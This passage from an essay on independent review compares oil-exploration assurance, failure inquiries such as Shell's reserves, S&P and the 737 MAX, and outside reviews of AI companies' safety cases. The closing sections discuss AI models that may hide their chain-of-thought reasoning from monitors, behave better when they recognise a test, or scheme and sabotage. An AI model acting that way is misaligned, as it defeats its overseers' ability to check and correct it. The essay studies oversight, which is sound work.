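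Part of the gap may come from the definition of success. Veding notes that it is unclear whether companies forecast the chance of any discovery or of one above some minimum size. Suppose a team gives a 30% chance of finding at least 10 million barrels, and the well finds 2 million. The regulator may record a discovery even though the team's forecast event didn't happen. *Can oil and gas exploration deliver on prediction?* (2018) reports that the chance of economic success is generally much lower than companies predict, because the volumes fall short. Explorers may therefore underestimate the chance of finding something but overestimate the chance of finding enough to be worth producing.

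Teams may also be protecting themselves. It is hard to blame a team for a dry well if it gave the prospect a 25% chance of success, while a large volume forecast helps to get the well drilled. Understating the chance of success and overstating the volume would then both serve the team's interests. The drilling records cannot show whether teams think this way.

Whatever the cause, a reviewer who made every forecast less optimistic would have made the estimated chances of success less accurate. AI safety cases also combine several judgements, such as whether a model has a dangerous capability and whether the safeguards would fail. A reviewer should check each one separately, because the errors may not all favour release.

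Forecasts from people with nothing to gain might show how much of the error comes from incentives. *Performance Tracking* (Citron, 2020) reports that the US Geological Survey's early estimates of discovery sizes on the American continental shelf were relatively accurate, while later publications by oil companies were often optimistic. But according to GEO ExPro, the Survey also overestimated the resources of nearly all of about 20 basins worldwide. The Survey had much less data than the companies, and more oil may yet be found in those basins, but a forecaster with no stake in drilling can still be badly wrong.

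### How an assurance team works

Larger oil companies probably began rigorous assurance in the 1980s, and the practice spread in the early 1990s after failed exploration programmes had cost shareholders a lot of money. Bond and colleagues describe how they think a team should work:

1. The company sets common definitions, software and rules for making estimates.
2. Early in a project, the assurance team meets the project team informally to discuss the region's geology and choose similar fields for comparison.
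3. As a decision approaches, the project team arranges a more formal review, where the assurance team challenges the estimates. A large, complex prospect may need several reviews and a small one only one.
4. The assurance team sends written feedback, ideally within a week. It recommends changes to the volume range and the chance of success, gives its reasons and suggests further work.
5. The project team settles its figures and presents the prospect to the decision-maker. The head of the assurance team may attend.
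6. After drilling, the assurance team compares the result with the forecast and recommends changes to the company's methods.

Bond and colleagues recommend permanent reviewers who stay for several years, partly because gaining useful experience can take up to a decade. They advise against placing reviewers in regional business units, where local managers can influence them. They also want reviewers to get to know a prospect early, because a team unfamiliar with it tends to be too conservative. This agrees with the earlier model, in which an outsider with limited access blocks more of the safe AI models.

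The recommended team is only partly independent, because it reports to the head of exploration, who also manages the people who want to drill. The head of exploration must divide a limited budget among competing prospects, and so has good reason to find out which project teams exaggerate most. But the head must also win that budget from the company's leaders, which is easier if all the forecasts are high. The recommended team is therefore better placed to correct differences in optimism between project teams than optimism that the whole department shares.

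When the project team and the assurance team disagree, the project team's figures usually go to the decision-maker, with a written note of the difference. In a few companies, the assurance team produces the final figures and is responsible for them. Bond and colleagues do not compare the accuracy of the two arrangements.

Some explorers call assurance teams the "risk police", and some business units have let prospects go ahead without a review. Bond and colleagues think senior managers should refuse to consider any prospect that has not been reviewed.

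Many companies also neglect the last step. Citron describes a 2015 survey in which 37 of 48 assurance teams said they regularly reviewed wells after drilling, but only 40% of those 37 shared the results with the exploration staff. So in roughly two-thirds of the companies, the assurance team did not regularly tell the people who made the estimates how accurate they had been.

### Amoco's bonus for accuracy

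The American oil company Amoco introduced a formal assurance process around 1990. The process included standard software, training in risk assessment, formal reviews after drilling, and a Prospect Quality Team to make evaluations consistent. Each year Amoco combined the forecasts for all the prospects it drilled, at least 28, into one forecast of the total volume it would discover.

*Fourteen Years of Risk Assessment at Amoco and BP* (McMaster and Carragher, 2003) reports that discoveries in the first three years fell short of the forecasts by 37% to 48%. Bond and colleagues report that each year's total was below the P80 of the combined forecast. If the forecasts were good, a total should fall that low only one year in five, so the chance of three such years in a row would be less than 1%.

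Amoco then offered its technical staff a reward if the year's total fell between the P70 and P30 of the combined forecast. Over the next three years, the shortfalls shrank to between 1% and 14%, within the limits management had set.

In the seventh year, Amoco discovered 42% more than it had forecast. Two of the 48 wells caused the error, because geologists had used the same faulty method for both to convert seismic travel times into depths. The review after drilling found the mistake, the company corrected the method everywhere, and the next year's total was back within the limits.

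The bonus had some advantages. It rewarded accuracy instead of caution, since a forecast that was far too low also lost the bonus. It scored the whole year's wells together, which reduced the effect of luck at any one well. It also rewarded the people who made the estimates, so it could improve an estimate before any reviewer saw it.

But staff could also have earned the bonus without forecasting better. Even when a forecast is accurate, the result has only a 40% chance of falling between its P70 and P30. Doubling the width of the range on a logarithmic scale would raise that chance to about 71% but make the forecast less useful. A better scheme would also reward narrow ranges, provided that results fell within them as often as they should.

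Staff could also have chosen wells that were easier to forecast, or adjusted their estimates of what they had found. The first estimate of a discovery's size often rests on a single well, as Milkov points out, and can change a lot later. Someone who is not eligible for the bonus should therefore measure the result, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did.

### BP's improvement without accuracy pay

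BP relied on peer review, a traffic-light system for rating risks, and networks of staff who shared technical lessons from failed wells. It did not link pay to the results of its risk assessments, but it did use incentives to reduce competition for the budget. According to Bond and colleagues, unit managers had incentives to give up money for their own projects when another unit had a better one.

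McMaster and Carragher, who both worked for BP by then, conclude that there is no single right approach. They report that commercial success rates rose from less than 20% to more than 60%, and that high-risk wells (those with less than a 20% chance of success) fell from over 60% of the total to under 10%. Yearly discoveries more than doubled.

These figures are a poor test of whether tying pay to accuracy was necessary. They combine BP with Amoco from 1990 onwards, so they don't show how much BP alone improved. A higher success rate also doesn't mean forecasts became more accurate, because a company that drills only safe prospects can succeed often and still overestimate the size of every discovery.

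The shift to safer wells could explain part of the rise. Suppose high-risk wells succeed 10% of the time and other wells 35%. Reducing the share of high-risk wells from 60% to 10% would raise the overall success rate from 20% to about 33%, even if every geologist's judgement stayed the same. The rest may have come from better estimates or better technology, since seismic imaging was also improving quickly.

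BP's record also shows that tracking the accuracy of forecasts is not enough to prevent overestimates. By 1999 the company had done this for about 15 years (Harper 1999, *Deepwater Exploration*). Bond and colleagues report that Harper's review of those years found that BP had overestimated volumes, particularly in deep water, where it had used its most advanced technology.

### Chevron and ExxonMobil

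Chevron's overseas exploration company began its process in 1989. A single unit assessed each prospect's geological risk, volumes, engineering and economics, so that managers could compare prospects from different countries on the same basis. The process included feedback after drilling.

Otis (1995) reports in *Five Year Look Back at Risk Assessment and Estimation of Hydrocarbon Volumes* that the feedback showed explorers had put their chances of success in too narrow a band. They had underestimated the chances for safe prospects and overestimated them for risky ones. Their volume ranges were also too narrow or too optimistic. After Chevron changed how staff set the ranges, results fitted them better.

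Each correction followed from a specific, measured error, so Chevron is a good example of how feedback can help, but it is weaker evidence that independent review does. Otis later told Bond and colleagues that rigorous assurance had made the greatest difference when Chevron combined it with the assessment process, but this was the personal judgement of someone who had helped to run it.

*A five year look-back at exploration value-added* (1996) reports that Chevron's results from 1990 to 1994 were consistent with its forecasts and that exploration made money overall. But wells in known producing areas added value every year, while those in new areas consistently destroyed it, a difference that the total alone would not have shown.

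ExxonMobil has published the largest record by a single company. Rudolph and Goulding (2017) analysed its exploration wells from 1994 to 2015 in *Benchmarking exploration predictions and performance using 20+ yr of drilling results*. Bond and colleagues put the number of prospects at 553. Forecasts of the chance of success and of volume were "objective", meaning that overall they were neither too high nor too low. Errors for individual wells were still large, and the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) gives the median volume error for successful wells as 40% in either direction.

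ExxonMobil had senior advisers review prospects, and it used a single risk model and the same assessment standards worldwide. Its record shows that a company can avoid forecasts that are too optimistic overall for two decades, even when its staff work for the business that wants to drill. But the standards were already long established, so there is no earlier period to compare with. The record also does not separate the effect of the senior reviewers from that of the common standards.

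### Which changes improved the forecasts

Amoco's first three years of review suggest that review alone may not be enough, although the forecasts might have been even worse without it. A new assurance team also needs time to train people and learn from its first wells, and some of the early estimates may predate the process.

The bonus fits the timing of Amoco's improvement better. But by then Amoco also had three years of drilling results to learn from, and those poor results had presumably made managers less willing to accept high forecasts. With one company and one change, nobody can tell these explanations apart. The same doubt applies to paying auditors for accuracy in Gujarat, because they had also just received feedback.

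Feedback has the most direct support, since reviews after drilling found specific mistakes at both Amoco and Chevron. But people at BP and in the Norwegian industry continued to overestimate despite years of feedback. Feedback probably works best when the company tells the people who made the estimates how the wells turned out and then changes its methods.

When companies shift to lower-risk wells, any improvement in their forecasts over time is harder to interpret. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration* (2026) describes how companies in Norway began to concentrate on prospects near existing pipelines and platforms after oil prices fell in 2014. Geologists know these areas well and should find them easier to forecast. To tell whether judgement has improved, a researcher would have to compare forecasts for similar wells over time.

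The industry-wide figures are the strongest reason to doubt that assurance has a large effect. Assurance had become widespread by the early 1990s, yet Norwegian forecasts were still 2.5 times too high from 1998 to 2007. Some of those companies may have had weak assurance teams or none, so the figures don't rule out large benefits at the best companies. But they suggest that assurance, as most companies practised it, left much of the optimism in the forecasts.

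Milkov suggests that this also happens because companies choose reviewers for their experience, technical knowledge and influence, and rarely check how accurate the reviewers' own forecasts have been. A respected expert may forecast little better than a junior colleague. Milkov recommends that companies record each person's forecasts and rely on the people whose forecasts prove accurate.

### Who recommends assurance

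Bond, Citron and Weaver all work for Rose & Associates, a consultancy. Citron, Bond and Carragher say in *Exploration Assurance Team Best Practices* (2017) that they advise clients on setting up assurance. Citron previously served on Amoco's assurance team and Weaver on Chevron's, and by 2022 Otis and Carragher were also with Rose & Associates. The people who know most about assurance therefore also gain if other companies adopt it.

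This doesn't make their evidence false, and they report Amoco's bad years as well as its good ones. But companies with embarrassing results have less reason to publish them. Milkov observes that oil companies tend to praise their own forecasts in recent accounts, while independent studies of public data still find large errors.

No study has assigned assurance teams to companies or prospects at random. As with internal audit departments, companies that chose to have assurance teams may have differed in other ways, such as having better geologists or more data.

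An oil company could run a much better test with records it may already have. Bond and colleagues advise the company to document both sets of figures when the two teams disagree. After drilling, it could count how often the assurance team's figure was closer to the result. It would also need to get the assurance team's estimates for some prospects it had decided not to drill, and then drill a few of those at random. Otherwise, the team's most pessimistic estimates would never be tested. Few companies would pay to drill so many unpromising wells, but an AI company could do something similar cheaply by having its safety-case authors and reviewers separately forecast the results of tests it already plans to run.

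## Investigations of cases in which independent review failed

Official investigators can read a company's emails, question its staff and reconstruct how a bad estimate got past the people responsible for catching it. But they can't tell how often the same safeguards work, because disasters that reviewers prevent don't lead to inquiries. Suppose 1,000 projects each contain a serious hazard. Independent reviewers check 900 of them and catch the hazard 95% of the time. The other 100 have no reviewer, and their staff catch it half the time. Reviewers would have approved 45 of the 95 projects that failed. Judged from inquiries into those failures, review would look nearly useless, although it had cut the failure rate from 50% to 5%.

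Investigators know how events turned out, so a warning may look clearer to them than it did to the people who received it.

### Shell's oil reserves

An oil company's proved reserves, which it reports to investors, are the oil and gas it is reasonably certain to recover from known fields under existing conditions. In early 2004, Shell announced that it had overstated its proved reserves. The correction came to 4.47 billion barrels, or 23% of the proved reserves it had reported for the end of 2002, according to the SEC's *Royal Dutch Petroleum Company and The "Shell" Transport and Trading Co* (2004). Shell settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings.

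Staff in Shell's operating units made the estimates, following company guidelines that were looser than the SEC's rules. Investors paid close attention to the reserves replacement ratio, which compares the reserves a company adds with the amount it produces. After several years of lagging its competitors on this ratio, Shell asked a team in 1997 whether its estimates were too conservative. Shell changed the guidelines in 1998, and the change accounted for nearly 40% of the proved reserves it added that year. Shell told investors only that its estimation methods "have been refined". Shell could improve its figures without learning anything new, as an AI company could by rewording a danger threshold.

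One person, the Group Reserves Auditor, reviewed the estimates. The auditor was a retired Shell engineer who worked part-time, had no staff and visited each operating unit about once every four years. The auditor had little training in the SEC's rules, could not make units follow them, and reported to the managers of the exploration and production business under audit. From January 1999 to September 2003, the auditor did not rate any unit "unsatisfactory".

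The auditor nevertheless noticed some of the largest errors, warning in three consecutive annual reports that Shell's Nigerian reserves depended on unrealistic hopes of higher production. In the January 2002 report, the auditor also called the company's practice for new fields too lenient in some cases, but managers left the reserves on the books.

On other occasions the auditor was more lenient than the staff who prepared the estimates. In 1997 Shell counted as reserves more than 550 million barrels from Gorgon, an Australian gas field for which it had no sales contract or firm development plan. None of its partners in the field had counted any. When local technical staff favoured removing these reserves in 2000, the auditor supported keeping them.

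The law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell investigated for the board's audit committee, and its summary appears in Shell's *The report to the Group Audit Committee and the reserves recategorisation review* (2004). The auditor said that being more forceful "would probably have cost me my job in those days". Fear of losing the job may explain the auditor's restraint, but it doesn't explain why the auditor advised managers on justifying doubtful reserves. The auditor was a former Shell engineer and may have thought like the people under review.

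A stronger auditor might still have changed little, because Shell's senior executives already knew about the problem. In February 2002 Walter van de Vijver, the head of exploration and production, warned the managing directors that 2.3 billion barrels might be at risk. The chairman, Philip Watts, had held van de Vijver's job before him, including when Shell first counted Gorgon. In November 2003 van de Vijver wrote to Watts of being "sick and tired about lying about the extent of our reserves issues". The audit committee had asked for a briefing on reserves that October, but executives did not tell it about a new audit that rated the Nigerian estimates unsatisfactory.

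Reserves also counted towards the scorecards that helped to set pay at Shell. Davis Polk recommended removing reserves from the scorecards because people at Shell had come to see their inclusion as an important influence on behaviour, whether or not it affected pay by much. The firm's summary does not estimate how much of the overstatement the scorecards caused.

Both executives resigned, and Shell paid American and British regulators $150 million (Lorenzetti, 2004, *US, UK regulators confirm Shell reserves settlement; investigations linger*). The company moved its reserves auditors into its internal audit department, gave them more staff and direct access to the audit committee, and had them examine every major operating unit each year. It also tightened the guidelines and brought in outside experts.

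The new process soon found more errors. Statementdog's *殼牌 (SHEL) 2004 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Shell's results call for the end of 2004, records a further cut of about 1.4 billion barrels, roughly a tenth of the remaining reserves, which Shell said it had not anticipated. The old review had evidently missed a great deal, but Shell changed the auditors' independence, resources and rules at the same time, so nobody can tell which change exposed the extra errors.

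### S&P and Morningstar

Shell's auditor answered to the managers under review. At S&P, the law and company policy separated the analysts from the sales staff, and compliance officers screened emails between the two groups and listened to their calls. The SEC's *In the Matter of S&P Global Ratings* (2022) describes how this separation failed over five days in August 2017.

An issuer hired S&P to rate a mortgage-backed security, the agency's first of that type in more than two years. To earn a AAA rating, the deal needed a minimum cushion against losses. An S&P analyst miscalculated the minimum, and in July the agency told the issuer that its cushion of 0.65% was enough. On 4 August, S&P's analysts discovered that the agency's criteria required 0.75%. The issuer was already selling the deal, and threatened to drop S&P and end the relationship.

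S&P's sales staff then emailed and telephoned the analysts repeatedly. In one email, a compliance officer deleted a sentence about the "major ramifications" for S&P's return to this market, but another officer sent the analysts the same email with the sentence intact. The same thing happened with another email on 9 August.

The analysts tried to make up the missing 0.1 percentage points by taking into account a clause that the issuer had urged them to consider. The clause would change the order of payments under certain conditions. On 7 August they told the issuer that it was enough to close the gap, but on 8 August they said it wasn't. That evening, S&P's chief credit officer asked whether they had run a scenario "to find the 10", meaning the missing ten hundredths of a percentage point.

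The clause would provide the missing protection if the economy had at least a modest downturn within 15 years. S&P's official forecasts covered only the next three to five years, so the analysts did their own research and concluded that a downturn was likely. A committee unanimously approved the rating on 9 August, shortly before the issuer priced the deal.

An internal risk review group disagreed with the analysts' reasoning. The analysts had assumed a downturn when deciding whether the clause would take effect, but milder conditions when estimating losses on the mortgages. Each assumption seems to have favoured the deal. The group accepted, however, that the analysts had not misapplied S&P's criteria. S&P added new members to the final committee, which heard both sides and unanimously approved the rating.

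This is good evidence that the separation failed, but not that the rating was too high. The SEC did not have to prove that the pressure worked, because the rule forbids sales staff from even trying to influence a rating. The analysts may have been right about the clause, but they looked for an argument when they already knew which answer the client needed and how large the gap was. An analyst who keeps trying scenarios until one closes the gap tends to select errors that favor the client, like an author who tries several analyses and keeps the most reassuring one.

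S&P itself reported the episode to the SEC, paid a $2.5 million penalty and withdrew the ratings. It also banned contact between sales staff and analysts about a rating in progress, except for chaperoned contact with certain senior managers.

At Morningstar, a smaller rating agency, analysts did some of the selling themselves. Company policy barred them from discussing fees or negotiating terms, but the law also barred them from other sales work. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC* (2020), the director of business development told analysts to find and pursue new clients. A company spreadsheet listed analysts as the lead contact for more than 45 prospects.

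An analyst at the rating agency Morningstar published a commentary saying that Morningstar would rate a prospective client's debt higher than competing agencies had, and sent it to the prospective client the same day. The client later hired Morningstar. Morningstar paid $3.5 million to settle the SEC's conflict of interest charges and withdrew the affected ratings. Business Insurance's *Morningstar to pay $35M to settle conflict of interest charges* reports that Morningstar pointed out that the SEC had not alleged any effect on its ratings. Still, an analyst who has promised a client a higher rating will find it awkward to break that promise.

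### The RAF's Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression. The Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod about 18 months earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the independent inquiry he led, called the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

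BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts of the safety case, and the ministry's project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's summary, says that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that the company gave a misleading impression of its work when handing it over.

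Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the fatal hazard was among those nobody had properly dealt with. Officials signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE and was supposed to advise the ministry. According to The Independent, it signed off BAE's work without reading the company's reports or checking the work properly. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

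QinetiQ may have had a reason to be compliant. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report* explains that the company came out of the ministry's own research agency, which the government split in two in 2001 as part of a partial privatisation. The new company had to win business, and the ministry was an obvious customer, so QinetiQ might not have wanted to delay a project that the ministry was keen to finish.

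But the review puts more weight on the belief among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fleet that has flown for 30 years without a catastrophic fire could still face an almost 10% risk of one each year, at 95% confidence. Nimrods had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had grown used to the leaks. This looks more like overconfidence than motivated optimism, and a different fee arrangement would not have corrected it unless it also gave QinetiQ a reason to read the reports.

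The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, and *The Nimrod Review* concluded that the cuts and reorganisations had distracted staff from airworthiness.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write safety cases in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming the aircraft were safe. He cited evidence from a railway inspector to the inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which described safety cases written by outside consultants as "completely ineffective".

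He also found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check whether the authors had followed the process rather than whether the argument was sound. Anthropic's annual check by an outside firm has the same limit. After the review, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to provide independent regulation and assurance. The reforms made oversight more independent, but they also had safety cases written by people who worked more closely with the aircraft. This fits the earlier finding that a reviewer's or author's knowledge can matter as much as their bias.

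### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

Boeing did not classify the MCAS software as safety-critical. Congressional investigators quoted by Good Morning America concluded that Boeing played down MCAS to avoid closer scrutiny by the FAA and extra pilot training. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react quickly if MCAS went wrong. Federal guidelines assume a reaction within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and described the situation as "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee (2020). Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test, and no rule required it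 to.

Congress had told the FAA to delegate part of its certification work to manufacturers. Boeing employees called authorized representatives therefore checked, on the FAA's behalf, whether the company's designs met the rules. They knew the aircraft well, and the FAA would have needed many more engineers to do the work itself. But they depended on Boeing for their pay and careers.

The committee found several cases in which these representatives did not pass on important safety information to the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA, and that Boeing did not adequately change the design. The FAA's own technical experts did not work for Boeing, but the committee found that FAA managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

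Democratic staff wrote the committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), so it is one party's account. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. They may be right, in which case a reviewer who checked only for compliance could have approved the aircraft without making a mistake. The committee concluded the same and called for changes to the regulatory system.

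Congress responded in December 2020 by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each new representative, forbids managers to interfere with representatives' work, and requires manufacturers to disclose more information about safety-critical systems. The law limits the pressure on representatives, but they still have a stake in the outcome because they work for the manufacturers.

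### Incentives, competence and authority

The table separates three kinds of failure. In an incentive failure, the reviewer had a reason to be lenient. In a failure of competence or resources, the reviewer was unable to do the job well. In a failure of authority, the reviewer's objection did not stop the decision.

| Case | Incentive | Competence or resources | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | The auditor feared for the job and reported to the managers under review | One part-time auditor with little training | The auditor could not remove reserves, and executives did not act on the warnings |
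| S&P | Sales staff pressed analysts to keep a client | Analysts made an error and misunderstood advice on the criteria | The risk review group could object but not overrule |
| Morningstar | Analysts recruited clients whose debt they might rate | The policy covered only fees and terms | No known objection |
| Nimrod | The adviser may have wanted to please its customer | The adviser did not read the reports, and nobody consulted the crews | The adviser signed off the work when it could have refused |
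| 737 MAX | Boeing employed the FAA's representatives | The FAA lacked the test results | FAA managers overruled their own experts |

Incentives played some part in every case, though for the Nimrod the evidence is thin. Competence and authority mattered too, so a reform that changed only the reviewer's pay would probably have left much of the problem in place. At Shell, S&P and Boeing, someone objected to the estimate or raised a concern before the decision became final or the harm became public, but could not stop the decision themselves.

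In the experiments on internal auditors, reporting to the board's audit committee did not reliably make auditors more candid, but Shell's case suggests another way it could help. Shell's auditor had already put serious warnings in writing, and the executives who received them kept the reserves on the books. Sending the same reports directly to the committee could have helped.

The authority to withhold approval helps little if the reviewer doesn't check the work. QinetiQ had that authority, but it signed off BAE's work without checking it properly. A veto would have helped Shell's auditor with the Nigerian reserves, but not with the Gorgon reserves, which the auditor wanted to keep on the books.

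The inquiries probably make ignored warnings look more reliable than they are. Engineers and auditors also raise concerns that turn out to be mistaken, but these are rarely examined because inquiries usually follow failures. To judge whether reviewers should be able to stop a decision, a company would have to record all their objections, including those it overruled without harm, and count how many proved correct.

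## What outside reviewers of AI safety cases have found

The outside reviews of AI safety cases are too recent for anyone to know which were right, but they do show whether reviewers who read a case estimate a higher risk than its author did. So far, reviewers have mostly accepted the companies' conclusions but criticised the reasoning behind them. On the important question of whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed, the reviewer's assessment was less reassuring than the company's public report, but barely more worrying than its private one.

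### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

The practice report that Anthropic commissioned in 2025 covered sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions by the models that go against their developers' intentions and contribute to a later catastrophe. Its authors judged this risk "very low but not negligible". METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

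A small METR team worked on the review from 20 August to late October. Anthropic gave the team the unredacted report, a draft of the company's own internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier finding that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR also had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether the company had misrepresented anything. It interviewed only one before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

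METR graded 16 claims in the report. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought Anthropic was overconfident about both, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion but did not change the conclusion.

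The most useful result came from a follow-up question METR asked Anthropic about its training. Developers can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training rewards or punishes what the model writes there, the reasoning may come to look more innocent than it is. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The original answer favoured the company, but it looks more like ignorance than motivated optimism, since Anthropic found the contrary evidence itself once METR asked.

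An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new, because Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier ones before publication. Anyone who compares only the two published documents will therefore underestimate how many changes the reviewer prompted.

Ten of the 12 remaining issues gave readers less reason to feel reassured than Anthropic's report did. The other two were only requests for more clarity, and none was a complaint that Anthropic had been too cautious. Motivated optimism would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary reviewing, because reviewers of a safety argument spend their time looking for flaws in it.

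METR had to rely on some answers that it could not directly verify, including Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. That estimate mattered for judging whether the model's abilities might have increased sharply. An agreement with METR also let Anthropic examine the review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes.

### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

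Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and concluded that the evidence in the report did not adequately support it.

The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it left out of its argument the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

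METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

A reviewer working before the release would not have had that evidence and might have told Anthropic to run better tests first, even though the estimate later turned out to be reasonable. A retrospective review that scored only the final estimate would miss the weakness in the tests, because an author can reach an acceptable figure by a method that will fail on a more dangerous model.

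The miscounted answer is a small error in the company's favour. Motivated optimism could explain it, but so could an analyst's fatigue.

METR had also reviewed Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March. It examined versions dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later one (METR, 2026). Besides Anthropic's evidence, the reviewers used METR's own measurements of the model and preliminary results from several unreleased tests. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator, METR again found the risk low and again worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested.

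METR had raised the same objection five months earlier. Either Anthropic had not solved the problem, or METR's staff take it more seriously than Anthropic's do. Unlike another review by METR, a review by a different organisation could help to show which explanation is right.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

The harshest review came from people with almost no access to Google DeepMind. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the source of the CrowdStrike example, was the work of six people from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and the nonprofit SaferAI. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. The company clarified the safety case's main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers worked from published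 documents.

They could not establish what the safety case was for. Google DeepMind might have used it to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, or written it purely as research. Several of its terms were also too vague to test:

- The case promised to rule out "severe harm" without defining it. The reviewers had to supply a definition of their own, which was a loss of more than $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
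- It did not specify whether the "model" included the tools, memory and safeguards that would surround it in use.
- It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- It did not explain what later observation would make the case invalid, although the company was actively trying to improve some of the abilities that the model had to lack for the argument to hold.

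The reviewers found that Google DeepMind's evidence was weaker than its claims. The company's tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the key claim that the model would lack the same abilities in real use. For the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, the company listed its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an analogy to human employees.

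The reviewers tested whether the argument was good enough for a decision with very high stakes. They did not produce their own risk estimate, so their criticisms do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was more dangerous than its developer thought. To counter the authors' confirmation bias, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They also applied standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where tests of a product's behaviour are never enough on their own. Someone with no shares in Google could have written the same safety case and received the same criticism. The reviewers attribute the gaps to the state of the field and praise Google DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly.

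Poor access made the reviewers' criticism less certain. Some of the documents they found missing, such as a full hazard analysis, may exist inside the company. The reviewers think that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for those documents, instead of spending weeks reconstructing what they might contain.

Their advice on method also applies to better-informed reviewers. They suggest that a reviewer judge the remaining risk before reading the developer's assessment of it, and the lawsuit experiments support this approach.

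### Whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed

METR's access differed greatly between chapters of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. For the chapter on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. For the chapter on automated research, METR also had a large amount of internal data. The misalignment chapter also contains a review by Claude, which Anthropic both trains and appoints as a reviewer.

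METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. They disagreed about whether those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which METR thought plausible. The threshold centers on a doubling in the pace of progress, so a small difference in the estimated pace could determine whether the models had crossed it.

Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that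 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's estimate was close to what Anthropic had written privately. The larger gap was between Anthropic's private and public wording, and METR could reveal it only because it had read the private version and had the right to discuss it. A single figure of 1.97 is not evidence that Anthropic's estimates cluster just below its thresholds, as pollution readings in Gujarat did below the legal limit. But a reviewer who recorded Anthropic's near misses over several reports could check for that pattern.

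METR then made its own estimate, which goes further than reviewing someone else's. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. As Brinsa notes, the team did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

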